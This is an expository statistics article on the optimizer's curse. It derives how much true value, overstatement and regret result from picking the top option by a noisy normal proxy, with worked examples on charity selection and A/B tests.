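# How much true value is gained by optimising a proxy with normally distributed error

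## The model and the three quantities it yields

People who choose among options can seldom observe what they want from them, so they rank the options by a number that stands in for it, called a *proxy*, and take the top one. For example, an oil company that wants oil in the ground relies on a geologist's estimate, and a grant-maker who wants to save lives relies on a spreadsheet of projected costs and effects. How much an option has of what the chooser wants is its *true value*, or target utility, which the chooser learns only later, if ever.

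Even if a proxy's errors are symmetric around zero, the option with the highest score is worth less, on average, than its score, because high scores come partly from high value and partly from upward error. This shortfall depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences in value between options. If values and errors are both normally distributed, the shortfall has an exact and fairly short formula.

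True value is unknown at the time of choice. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) use the term for the value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Their example, reprinted in Ben-Haim's (2019) *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, is a $50,000 consulting study that produces an estimate, when working out the true value might cost millions. A true value can therefore be an expectation over an uncertain future, and the error includes only what better analysis would have removed.

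### A score made of value and error

Write U for an option's true value and V for its proxy. The model is one line:

V = U + error.

The values of a normally distributed quantity, such as adult height, cluster symmetrically around an average and quickly become rarer on either side, forming a bell-shaped curve. The curve is fully determined by its mean, which is its centre, and its standard deviation, which measures its width. About two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% within two. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. It has its own name because when independent quantities are added, their variances add too, but their standard deviations do not.

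In the model, the options' true values have mean μ and standard deviation σ_U, the *spread of true values*. Errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ_ε. Value and error are independent, so knowing an option's true value doesn't help predict whether its proxy score is too high or too low. Proxy scores therefore have mean μ and variance σ_U² + σ_ε².

E[U] is the expectation of U, its average over all options. E[U | V = v] is a *conditional expectation*, the average of U over only those options whose proxy score is v. Someone choosing an option that scores 250 wants to know E[U | V = 250], the average true value of options with that score.

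### Deriving the shrinkage factor

Take an option with score v and ask how plausible it is that its true value is some number u. Two things must have happened together. An option worth u must have turned up, and the bell curve for true values makes the likelihood of that proportional to exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ_U²). The error must also have come out at exactly v − u, with a likelihood proportional to exp(−(v − u)² / 2σ_ε²). Because value and error are independent, the two likelihoods multiply, and the exponents add:

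exp( −(u − μ)² / 2σ_U² − (v − u)² / 2σ_ε² ).

The score v is known, so this is a function of u alone. Its exponent is a quadratic with a negative leading term, which makes the function another bell curve. The mean of a bell curve lies under its peak, and at the peak the slope of the exponent is zero:

(u − μ) / σ_U² = (v − u) / σ_ε².

Multiplying both sides by σ_U²σ_ε² gives σ_ε²(u − μ) = σ_U²(v − u). Replace v − u by (v − μ) − (u − μ), collect the terms in u − μ, and divide:

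u − μ = [σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_ε²)] (v − μ).

The fraction in brackets is the *shrinkage factor*, λ. It lies between 0 and 1, and the result is

E[U | V = v] = μ + λ(v − μ).

On average, a fraction λ of the difference between an option's score and the mean score is true value, and the rest is error.

For example, if the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50, the variances are 10,000 and 2,500, so λ = 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.8. An option that scores 250 then has an expected true value of 0.8 × 250 = 200, and the other 50 points are, on average, error. The true values of options with this score are normally distributed around 200 with a variance of λσ_ε² = 2,000, which is a standard deviation of about 45, so roughly 13% of these options are worth more than 250.

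Dividing the top and bottom of λ by σ_U² gives λ = 1 / (1 + σ_ε²/σ_U²), so λ depends only on the ratio of the two variances. With a spread of 1,000 and an error of 500, λ is still 0.8. If the spread stays at 100 and the error doubles to 100, the ratio rises from a quarter to one, λ falls to 0.5, and the option that scored 250 has an expected value of 125. Doubling the error again lowers λ to 0.2 and the expected value to 50. Someone told that "these estimates are good to within 50 points" therefore also needs to know how much the options differ, because an error of 50 is small if they differ by hundreds but makes the estimates nearly useless if they differ by ten.

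The model applies no further discount to an option for having beaten its rivals. The options are independent, so once a chooser knows an option's own score, its rivals' scores add no information about its worth. An option that scores 250 has an expected value of 200 whether it came first of thirty or was the only one examined. A larger field does raise the winner's likely score (the case of thirty charities gives the formula), and a higher score contains more error in absolute terms.

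### Unbiased given the truth, too high given the score

The proxy is unbiased because its errors average zero, but a score of 250 still overstates the option's worth by 50 on average.

The word "unbiased" can refer to two different claims. Statisticians usually mean that if the true values are held fixed and the estimation is repeated many times, each estimate averages out to the true value. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) states this as a condition on the estimates, which in the notation used here is E[V | U] = U. The chooser would like the converse, E[U | V] = V, which means that the true values of all options with a given score average out to that score. In the model, the first claim holds, but the second holds only when the score equals the mean.

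An option can score 250 because it is worth 200 and had an error of +50, or because it is worth 300 and had an error of −50. The two errors are equally likely, but on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, options worth 200 are about twelve times as common as options worth 300 (the ratio is e^2.5). Overestimated options therefore heavily outnumber underestimated ones among those that score 250. Below the mean, underestimated options are the more common ones, and an option that scores −250 is worth −200 on average. The overestimates and underestimates cancel over all options, but a chooser who always takes the top of the ranking never picks the underestimated options at the bottom.

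The remedy implied by the formula is to replace each score v with μ + λ(v − μ). The adjusted score does satisfy the chooser's version of unbiasedness, for the winner as much as for any other option. Smith and Winkler propose this in Bayesian terms, as mixing each noisy estimate with the analyst's prior estimate of what such options are generally worth. Ben-Haim asks them where the probability distributions come from. This is a fair question, because a chooser sees scores, whose variance is σ_U² + σ_ε², and needs outside knowledge to split that sum in two, and a wrong split makes the correction wrong.

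Real estimates may also be biased because the people who make them are optimists or want their project to win. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö distinguish this systematic bias from the selection bias that arises from picking the option with the highest estimate. They fitted a statistical model to 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure between 2000 and 2014, with total cost overruns of $2.77 billion, and attributed only about 24% of the overrun to systematic bias. This figure depends on their model, since nobody learns what the rejected alternatives would have cost. Even so, it is a reason not to treat every overrun as evidence of dishonest or wishful forecasting. The basic model here assumes that systematic bias is zero.

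### Realised gain, overstatement and regret

Call the option with the highest proxy the winner, with proxy V_w and true value U_w, and call the highest true value on offer U_b. The winner and the best option may or may not be the same. Three averages, taken over many such choices, describe how the chooser fares:

- *Realised gain* is E[U_w] − μ, the true value of the winner minus the average true value of all options. It measures what the selection achieved compared with picking at random.
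- *Overstatement* is E[V_w − U_w], the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its worth.
- *Regret* is E[U_b − U_w], the value lost by not having taken the best option.

If option A is worth 220 and scores 210, while option B is worth 190 and scores 250, a chooser who goes by score takes B. The score overstates B's worth by 60, but the chooser loses only 30 by taking B instead of A.

Regret and overstatement are linked by simple arithmetic. Add V_w to U_b − U_w and subtract it again:

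U_b − U_w = (V_w − U_w) − (V_w − U_b).

So regret equals the overstatement minus the gap between the winner's proxy and the best option's true value. For A and B, regret is 60 − (250 − 220) = 30. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive this identity for randomised experiments in *Valuing Winners*. They call the overstatement the "selective" winner's curse and the gap the "global" winner's curse.

A short proof in Ben-Haim's notes adds a bound. The winner's proxy is at least as high as the proxy of the best option, because otherwise it would not have won. So V_w − U_b is at least as large as the best option's own error, and that error averages zero. The gap is therefore never negative on average. Two things follow: the overstatement is never negative, and regret is never larger than the overstatement. The argument needs unbiased estimates (in the statistician's sense) and makes no use of the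 bell curve at all. (Ben-Haim's word for the overstatement is "regret", so the notes need some care when read beside other work.)

In Smith and Winkler's example, three options have fixed, evenly spaced true values, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. When the true values are equal, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average, and this overstatement shrinks as the true values move apart. The figures in the 2006 paper made it shrink much too fast. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction, which puts the overstatement at 0.54 instead of 0.22 when the options are one unit apart. They attribute the mistake to an error in the simulation model but do not describe the error. However, subtracting the best option's true value from the winner's estimate, instead of the winner's own true value, gives 0.22 on average, and the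 withdrawn figures at the other spacings below also match this gap. The simulation therefore probably measured this gap instead of the overstatement. If so, subtracting the old column from the new one gives the regret.

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Overstatement | Winner's estimate minus best true value | Regret | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.33 |
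| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

Overstatement and regret do not rise and fall together. Overstatement is largest in the first row, but regret there is zero because the three options are equally good. Regret is largest somewhere in the middle, where the options differ enough for a wrong choice to matter but too little for the estimates to reliably prevent one.

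Which quantity matters depends on what the chooser will do with the score. For someone who must pick one of the options and won't use the score to publish a forecast or set a budget, only regret matters or, equivalently, realised gain, since the two always add up to the best option's lead over the average. For a ministry that has already chosen the winning programme and must decide how much benefit to promise, only the overstatement matters, because a promise based on a score that is 50 points too high will be 50 points too high as well. A firm that would have to pay to replace a working product with the winner of a test needs to consider both regret and the overstatement, since an inflated score can make a switch look worth its price when it is not.

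In the normal model with equally precise scores, if the winner's proxy is on average D above the mean, the realised gain is λD and the overstatement is (1 − λ)D. The adjustment μ + λ(v − μ) shrinks all scores towards the mean by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order, and the best available choice is still the option with the highest raw score. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) makes the same point about the effect in general, that the harm comes from a naive estimate of what the decision will bring and not from deciding badly. If some scores are noisier than others, λ differs between options and the adjustment can reorder them.

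### Where the idea and its names come from

The formula predates its uses in decision theory. Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) set out the data behind what he called the law of regression, now called regression to the mean. His book *Natural Inheritance* states the law in a form that corresponds directly to λ. On average, sons deviate from the average height by one third as much as the parent does, and in the same direction, so a father six inches above the average has sons who are about two inches above it.

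The application to choice came from corporate finance. In 1974, K. C. Brown published a note on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investments. Rasmusen (1992) recounts that Brown, and later Smidt, saw that the measured returns of adopted projects look overoptimistic simply because firms reject the projects that measure badly. Harrison and March (1984) gave organisation theory the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between the actual and estimated value of a choice. Smith and Winkler then named the negative surprise that selection causes the *optimizer's curse*, and complained that decision analysts did not understand or appreciate it well. The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

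Writers on AI alignment reached the same effect through Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways this happens. The first, *regressional Goodhart*, is the model of this section, in which the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, *New paper* (2018), uses V for the goal and U for the proxy, the reverse of the usage here.) Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four and say that it "cannot be avoided". This is true of regret, since rescaling an inexact score cannot reveal which option is best, but a chooser who knows λ can remove the overstatement entirely.

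*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the Garrabrant post from which the four categories come, disputes that the effect belongs under Goodhart's law. It argues that nothing breaks down, because the proxy was a decent but imperfect measure before optimisation and is no worse at the top of the range. In the normal model this objection is correct, because λ is the same at every score. A proxy score ten points higher means an expected value 10λ points higher, whether the starting score is 50 or 250.

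## Thirty charities judged with equal precision

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a charity evaluator who estimates how many lives each of thirty programmes would save per million dollars, and then funds the one with the highest estimate. True values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives. Every estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 50, so λ is 0.8, as in the example above. (A mean of zero implies that half of the programmes do harm, which is harsh on charities but keeps the arithmetic simple.)

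The shrinkage formula gives a charity's expected worth once the evaluator knows its score. To predict what a ranking of thirty charities will achieve, the evaluator also needs to know how high the top score is likely to be.

### From one score to the best of n

The scores of n options are n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s = √(σ_U² + σ_ε²). Subtracting μ from each score and dividing by s turns them into draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Write m_n for the average of the largest of n such draws, the *expected maximum*. The winner's expected proxy is then

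μ + s·m_n.

For the largest draw to equal x, one of the n draws has to equal x and the other n − 1 have to fall below it. If φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x, this gives

m_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

The integral has no simple general solution, but its values are tabulated: 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty. The value for three is also the overstatement in Smith and Winkler's example when the three options are equally good, because the option with the largest error then wins.

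The value of m_n grows slowly with the size of the field. In *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) approximate it as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ for any n from 2 to 100 million. This formula gives about 3.2 for a thousand draws and about 4.9 for a million.

To get the winner's true value, apply the shrinkage formula to its score. The formula is a straight line, so its average over all the scores with which an option might win equals its value at the average winning score. The winner's expected true value is therefore μ + λs·m_n, and since λ = σ_U²/s², this is

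μ + (σ_U²/s)·m_n.

Subtract this from the expected proxy, and the overstatement is (σ_ε²/s)·m_n. The true values are themselves n draws with standard deviation σ_U, so the best option on offer is worth μ + σ_U·m_n on average. The regret is the difference between that and the winner's true value:

σ_U(1 − σ_U/s)·m_n.

Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, derive the winner's value in the same way for a university department that interviews job candidates. They write the realised gain as the gain from error-free measurement, σ_U·m_n, times σ_U/s, which is the square root of λ. With λ = 0.8, selection achieves 89% of the gain from error-free measurement, although only 80% of each point of the winner's lead is real. The first figure is higher because errors also spread the scores out, which lengthens the winner's lead.

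### The results for thirty charities

With σ_U = 100, μ = 0 and m_30 = 2.04, the formulas give these averages, in lives per million dollars (each figure is rounded separately):

| Error σ_ε | λ | Winner's proxy | Winner's true value | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 204 | 204 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 228 | 183 | 46 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 289 | 144 | 144 | 60 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 457 | 91 | 365 | 113 |

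As the errors grow, the top-rated charity's estimated value rises while its true value falls. An evaluator with errors of 200 expects that charity to save 457 lives per million, but it saves 91. With errors of 50, the estimate is half as large and the chosen charity saves twice as many lives.

In ten thousand runs with errors of 50, titotal found a median overestimate of about 50 lives, or around 25% of the actual value. The formula gives 46 lives, which is 25% of the expected true value of 183. When the mean is zero, the ratio of overstatement to true value is exactly σ_ε²/σ_U². Adding charities increases the overstatement in lives but doesn't change this ratio.

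In later simulations with the same model, the blogger reported the winner's median true value as 181 lives with errors of 50 and 85 with errors of 200, slightly below the table's 183 and 91. Part of the reason is that the formulas give means. The largest of thirty draws is occasionally very high, which pulls its mean (2.04) above its median (2.00). This explains the two-life gap with errors of 50, but not the six-life gap with errors of 200, where the winner's true value varies almost symmetrically around its mean. The larger gap is more likely due to chance, since the winner's true value has a standard deviation of about 92 lives there and the median of a thousand runs would typically be off by about 4.

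Even with errors of 50, the highest-scoring charity was truly the best in only a narrow majority of runs, although when it wasn't, the best one usually scored in the top three. In one run, the winner scored about 50 lives more than a charity that was actually about 20 lives better. The regret of 22 is an average over all runs, including those in which the evaluator picked the best charity and lost nothing.

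### Small errors and large errors

If the errors are much smaller than the real differences between options, s is close to σ_U, and the overstatement is approximately

(σ_ε²/σ_U)·m_n.

The overstatement is proportional to the error variance, so halving the error's standard deviation cuts the overstatement to a quarter. Because s is approximately σ_U + σ_ε²/(2σ_U), the regret is approximately (σ_ε²/(2σ_U))·m_n, half the overstatement. An error standard deviation of 10 lives causes an overstatement of 2.0 and a regret of 1.0, and one of 20 lives causes an overstatement of 8.0 and a regret of 4.0.

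The loss grows with the square of the errors because small errors can only reverse the order of options that are nearly tied. Doubling the errors roughly doubles both the number of pairs close enough to swap and the value lost in a typical swap. This loss is half of the overstatement. The other half is the amount by which the top score exceeds the true value of the best option, which matters to the chooser only if they rely on the score as an estimate of value. With errors of 50, the two parts are still nearly equal (22 and 24 lives).

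If the errors are much larger than the real differences, s is close to σ_ε instead. As the errors grow, the overstatement is roughly σ_ε·m_n and increases without limit, while the realised gain is roughly (σ_U²/σ_ε)·m_n and falls towards zero. With errors of 1,000 lives, the winner would have a score of about 2,050 and a true value of about 20. The gain never becomes negative in this model, because even a very noisy score contains a little information, and a chooser with no information would do as well as someone picking at random.

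A common rule of thumb applies to this second regime. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence for the rule that, with thirty options, the disappointment is about twice the standard deviation of the estimates. This is the overstatement when all the options are equally good, m_30 σ_ε, where m_30 = 2.04. With errors of 50 in the charity model, the rule would give an overstatement of 102 lives, more than double the correct 46, because it ignores the real differences between charities that helped the winner rank first.

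### The highest score is still the best pick

An evaluator who learns this should still fund the charity with the highest score, because equal shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. Berman and colleagues point out that regret depends only on which option the chooser selects, not on its estimated value.

The highest score remains the best pick even if the true values are not normally distributed. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) cites the general result that, with normal errors of equal variance, an option's expected true value rises with its score for any distribution of true values. To see why, take two possible true values, a higher one u₁ and a lower one u₂, and ask how much more likely a score of v is under the first than under the second. The ratio of the two bell curves is

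exp( [2v(u₁ − u₂) − u₁² + u₂²] / 2σ_ε² ),

which increases with v. A higher score therefore shifts the odds towards the higher true value, whatever the odds were before. So an evaluator who has no idea what λ is can still choose correctly, as long as the errors are equally large.

The evaluator does need λ to forecast what the chosen charity will achieve. A foundation that promises its donors 228 lives per million will on average deliver 183. Such shortfalls do not cancel out over many decisions. Gelman describes work with Rogard and Lu, published in 2007, on decision trees. In this work, a planner faces many separate choices between two options and wants to know the value of the whole plan. If the planner picks the better-looking option each time and adds up the estimates, the total is too high. With a spread of 100 and errors of 50, each two-way choice adds an overstatement of about 13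 (m_2 is only 0.56), and a hundred of them add about 1,260. The remaining random errors do tend to cancel, which makes the inflated total look more reliable than it is.

The overstatement can also lead to a wrong decision when the foundation compares the winner with an option outside the ranking. Suppose it could instead fund an established programme that reliably saves 200 lives per million. The average top score of 228 is higher than this, but the expected true value of 183 is lower, so the foundation should fund the programme. With errors of 200, a foundation that took an average winning score at face value would wrongly reject any sure alternative worth between 91 and 457 lives. The same applies when the alternative is to keep the money.

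### What better measurement is worth

Regret can fall only if the scores become more accurate. The blogger set a puzzle about this, again with thirty charities and a spread of 100. A funder has $100 million to give to one charity and can either evaluate the charities in-house, with errors of 200 lives per million, or hire contractors who would reduce the errors to 50. How much should the funder be willing to pay the contractors?

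The in-house evaluation leads to a charity that saves 91 lives per million on average, and the contractors' evaluation to one that saves 183. If the contractors cost x million, only 100 − x million is left to donate, so the funder breaks even when

(100 − x) × 183 = 100 × 91.

This gives x = 50, exactly half of the budget, because s falls from 224 to 112 and the winner's true value is inversely proportional to s. The blogger's answer was $53 million, based on simulated medians of 85 and 181. By either calculation, the funder should be willing to pay about $1.7 million per charity for research.

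The result depends heavily on the assumption that the average charity achieves nothing. If the average charity saved 100 lives per million, selection would add as many lives as before, but the two winners would save 191 and 283, and the contractors would be worth 32% of the budget.

Liu and Chamberlain (2019), in *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?*, ask the same question about companies that test changes to their websites and products. In their model, a company estimates the value of N proposals and carries out the M with the highest estimates. If the average proposal is worth nothing, then reducing the error's standard deviation from σ₁ to σ₂ raises the value of the selected proposals by the fraction

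√(σ_U² + σ₁²) / √(σ_U² + σ₂²) − 1.

The formula for the percentage improvement contains neither N nor M, so the improvement is the same whether the company picks one proposal from thirty or fifty from a thousand. For the charities it is 100%. To check their derivations, Liu and Chamberlain simulated 351 combinations of parameters with 5,000 rounds each. Their predicted gain fell within the simulation's 95% interval for 339 of the combinations.

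Liu and Chamberlain applied the model to published summaries of real experiments. In 6,700 e-commerce tests, the measured effects on the share of visitors who buy something had a standard deviation of about 0.75%, part of which was measurement error. They give the spread of true effects as 0.6% in one place and 0.7% in another. Reducing errors from 0.8% to 0.4% would then raise the value of the selected proposals by 39% with the first figure or 32% with the second. In a set of 184 advertising experiments, where they put the spread of true effects at 10%, the same reduction would raise the gain from selection by only about 0.2%, because errors of 0.8% were already tiny compared with the differences between campaigns.

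Less noise lowers the expected estimate of the top proposals while raising their true value, so a company that judges its new testing system by the winners' scores would conclude that the system had done harm. Liu and Chamberlain call this a common pitfall. The contractors in the puzzle would have the same problem, because the funder would pay them up to $50 million and then see the top score fall from 457 to 228.

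Buying better measurement is also risky for a funder who makes only one choice, because the noisier evaluation will sometimes happen to lead to the better charity. The expected improvement is 91 lives per million, but the standard deviation of the improvement could be as high as 112. Liu and Chamberlain find that this uncertainty shrinks as a company selects more proposals, and conclude that improved prioritisation alone may justify a testing system only in larger organisations.

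The gain from a small reduction in error depends on how large the error already is. Reducing σ_ε by one point raises the winner's true value most when σ_ε is σ_U/√2, about 71 lives here, as differentiating that value with respect to σ_ε shows. At that level, the reduction adds 0.8 lives per million. When σ_ε is 10, it adds only 0.2, because there is little regret left to remove. When σ_ε is 200, it adds 0.4, because the scores remain very noisy.

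### More candidates or better scores

Instead of hiring contractors, the funder could keep the in-house method, with its errors of 200, and look at more charities. To match the contractors' result, m_n would have to double from 2.04 to 4.09, which takes about 26,000 charities by the approximation of Balakrishnan and colleagues. The winner's true value would then be 183, as with the contractors, but its score would be about 914 instead of 228.

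Assessing each charity repeatedly takes far less work. Averaging k independent assessments of a charity divides the error variance by k, so sixteen in-house assessments per charity reduce the error's standard deviation from 200 to 50. For thirty charities, that makes 480 assessments instead of 26,000. This works only if the errors are independent, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the assessors share.

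Even so, the funder shouldn't put everything into precision. With 480 assessments to distribute, the formula gives these results:

| Charities | Assessments of each | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 | 135 |
| 120 | 4 | 182 |
| 60 | 8 | 189 |
| 30 | 16 | 183 |

The best way to divide 480 assessments is to assess around sixty charities eight times each, but the result hardly changes between thirty and 120 charities. Assessing 480 charities once each is clearly worse.

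Skufca and ben-Avraham work out when to stop adding candidates if each evaluation has a fixed cost. Another candidate is worth evaluating as long as the increase in m_n, multiplied by σ_U²/s, exceeds that cost. In the charity model with errors of 50, the thirtieth charity raises the winner's expected value by only 1.3 lives per million, and ten charities give three quarters of the gain from thirty. With errors of 200, the thirtieth charity adds half as much. Worse measurement is therefore also a reason to stop searching sooner, which further lowers the chance of finding an exceptional option.

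Someone who finds it worthwhile to evaluate two candidates should evaluate at least three. A single evaluation achieves nothing without another to compare it with, so the gain from the first comparison, which is proportional to m_2, has to cover the cost of two evaluations. For any symmetric distribution, m_3 is exactly one and a half times m_2. The third candidate therefore adds half as much as the first comparison did, for half the cost, so evaluating it is worthwhile whenever the first comparison was. With errors of 50, the chooser should pick at random if each evaluation costs the equivalent of more than 25 lives per million.

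A chooser who evaluates candidates one by one can decide after each score whether to go on. If the best score so far is z standard deviations s above the mean, one more candidate is worth on average

(σ_U²/s)·[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))].

With errors of 50, this comes to 9 lives per million if the best charity so far scored 100, and 0.7 if it scored 228. Skufca and ben-Avraham warn that the connection between their mathematics and actual hiring is "mostly qualitative", since a committee rarely knows how much its candidates vary or how large its own errors are. The same caution applies to charities, especially to the exact break-even prices.

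### Pessimistic estimates and portfolios

Estimating low would correct the overstatement only if the evaluator were extremely pessimistic. In a test with errors of 200, the blogger found that the evaluator would have to underestimate every charity by about 350 lives on average for the winner's estimate to be right. The formula gives 365. By comparison, the best of the thirty charities truly saves only about 204 lives per million. An evaluator this pessimistic would rate a charity below its true value about 95% of the time.

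Since the deduction is the same for every charity, it does not affect the ranking. Liu and Chamberlain note that a constant bias drops out of their formula for the true value of the selected proposals. The deduction corrects the forecast only for the winner, and only when there are thirty charities. The runner-up's raw score is on average 289 lives too high, so deducting 365 leaves it 76 too low. With ten charities, the winner's raw score would be on average 275 too high, so the same deduction would leave it 90 too low. Multiplying the raw score by λ gives the right forecast in all these cases.

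Another precaution is to divide the money among several of the top charities. This reduces the overstatement but doesn't remove it, because the second and third charities also rank highly partly because of favourable errors. In the blogger's simulations, it also reduced the number of lives saved, and funding only the winner still maximised the expected number. The formulas give the same result if m_n is replaced with the average expected value of the top few draws, which is 1.67 for the top three of thirty. With errors of 200, the overstatement falls from 365 to 300 and the true value falls from 91 to 75. Both fall by 18%, so the forecast is still five times the true value.

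There are other reasons to divide the money. A single charity's true value varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 89 lives. Splitting the money equally among three independent charities reduces this to 52, which may matter to a funder who wants to avoid a complete failure. Some charities can also use only a limited amount of money well. And if one charity's score is much noisier than the others and nobody knows which, a small portfolio can save more lives than the top pick alone. The blogger found this after making one such charity's errors ten times as large as the rest.

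## Two versions in a randomised experiment

The charity model assumed that true values follow a bell curve. An online shop may want to know which of two checkout pages leads more visitors to buy. With only two pages, it is hard to say what such a curve would describe. The shop can still run a randomised experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test, by showing each visitor one of the pages at random and comparing the shares who buy. The true share for each page is then a fixed, unknown number, and the only chance is in how the visitors happen to behave.

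### The gap and the error

Suppose page A truly sells to Δ percentage points more of its visitors than page B. The measured shares have independent normal errors ε_A and ε_B, each with standard deviation σ. The shop picks A if Δ + ε_A − ε_B is positive. Variances add, so the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the shop picks the wrong page when this difference falls below −Δ. The probability of that is Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)), where Φ(x) is again the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. Each wrong choice costs Δ, so the regret is

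Δ·Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)).

To calculate the overstatement, we can write the two errors as ε_A = m + h and ε_B = m − h, where m is their average and h is half their difference. When the errors are normal with equal variance, m and h are independent. Only h affects which page wins, so m averages zero for the winner. The winner's expected error is therefore the average of a quantity that equals h when A wins (h > −Δ/2) and −h when B wins (h < −Δ/2).

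The height of the standard bell curve at x is φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), and its slope is −xφ(x). It follows that if a normal quantity has mean zero and standard deviation s, and every value below −t is replaced by zero, the average is s·φ(t/s). Here s is σ/√2 and t is Δ/2, so the cases in which A wins contribute (σ/√2)·φ(Δ/(σ√2)). Because h averages zero overall, the cases in which B wins contribute the same amount once the sign is reversed. The overstatement is the sum of the two:

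σ√2·φ(Δ/(σ√2)).

Suppose page B sells to 10% of visitors and page A to 11%, so that Δ is 1. The error then depends on how many visitors see each page:

| Visitors per page (approx.) | Error σ | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,400 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 3,600 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 900 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 56 | 4 | 2.22 | 0.43 |

The overstatement is (σ/√π)·exp(−Δ²/4σ²). The exponential factor makes it negligible until the error is comparable to the gap. This factor is about 1/55 at σ = 0.25 and 0.78 at σ = 1. Halving the error from 0.5 to 0.25 divides the overstatement by 40. In the charity model, halving a small error divided the overstatement only by four, because some of the thirty randomly drawn charities are usually close to tied at the top, however small the errors are.

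When the errors are very large, the shop picks the wrong page about half the time, so the regret levels off at Δ/2. The overstatement keeps growing with σ and approaches σ/√π, about 0.56σ, because the page with the more favourable error nearly always wins.

A shop that knows σ but not the gap Δ can still work out the worst case. The regret is largest when the gap is about 1.06σ, where it is 0.24σ, and the overstatement is largest at a tie, where it is 0.56σ. With 900 visitors per page and shares near 10%, σ is about one percentage point, so the shop loses at most about a quarter of a percentage point on average by picking the page that measured better.

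### Three options and shared errors

When the options are equally good, the overstatement is larger with more of them. It is 0.85σ for Smith and Winkler's three options and 1.03σ for four. Smith and Winkler call equality "in a sense, the worst possible case", which is true of the overstatement, but the regret is zero when all the options are equal.

The table below compares their corrected figures from 2007 for three evenly spaced options with the formula for two, taking σ as 1.

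| Distance between neighbouring true values | Overstatement, two options | Overstatement, three options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a spacing of 2 or more, the worst of the three options is at least four standard deviations below the best and almost never wins, so the two columns should agree. They do, which independently supports the corrected figures. The withdrawn values for the last two rows were 0.05 and 0.01.

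The overstatement and the regret are both smaller when the options' errors are positively correlated. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. In the normal case, a correlation of ρ between the errors changes σ√2 to σ√(2(1 − ρ)) in both formulas. With Δ and σ both 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls from 0.44 to 0.24 and the regret from 0.24 to 0.16.

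### Correcting for an unknown gap

The shop can't subtract the overstatement from the winner's score directly, because the formula contains the true gap, which the shop doesn't know. It could use the measured gap instead, which is roughly what the *bootstrap* does. A computer repeatedly draws new samples of visitors, with replacement, from the recorded data and picks a winner in each. The shop compares each simulated winner's score with the same page's average in the recorded data, then subtracts the average excess from the real winner's score.

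However, two equally good pages rarely get equal measurements. The measured gap between them averages 1.13σ, so the bootstrap treats a tie as a moderately clear win and subtracts too little. If the errors are normal and their size is known, the bootstrap removes about 71% of the overstatement when the pages are equally good.

*Cross-fitting* avoids using the same errors to choose a page and to measure it. The shop divides its visitors randomly into two halves, picks a winner using the first half and measures that page's sales in the second. It then swaps the halves and averages the two results. An error that helped a page win in one half has no effect on its measurement in the other. But the shop picks the worse page more often when it uses only half the data, so the cross-fitted estimate is a little low when the pages differ.

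A correction can estimate either the true value of the winner or the true value of the best version, which is higher by the amount of the regret. Berman and colleagues associate the first target with someone who will choose once and wants to know what to expect, and the second with someone who will keep experimenting. The bootstrap has a separate version for each target, and the shop still picks its winner using all the data. The normal formulas give the following average errors after correction, in units of σ.

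| True gap | Target | No correction | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Winner's value | 0.56 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0 | Best value | 0.56 | 0 | 0.33 |
| σ | Winner's value | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| σ | Best value | 0.20 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| 4σ | Winner's value | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| 4σ | Best value | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

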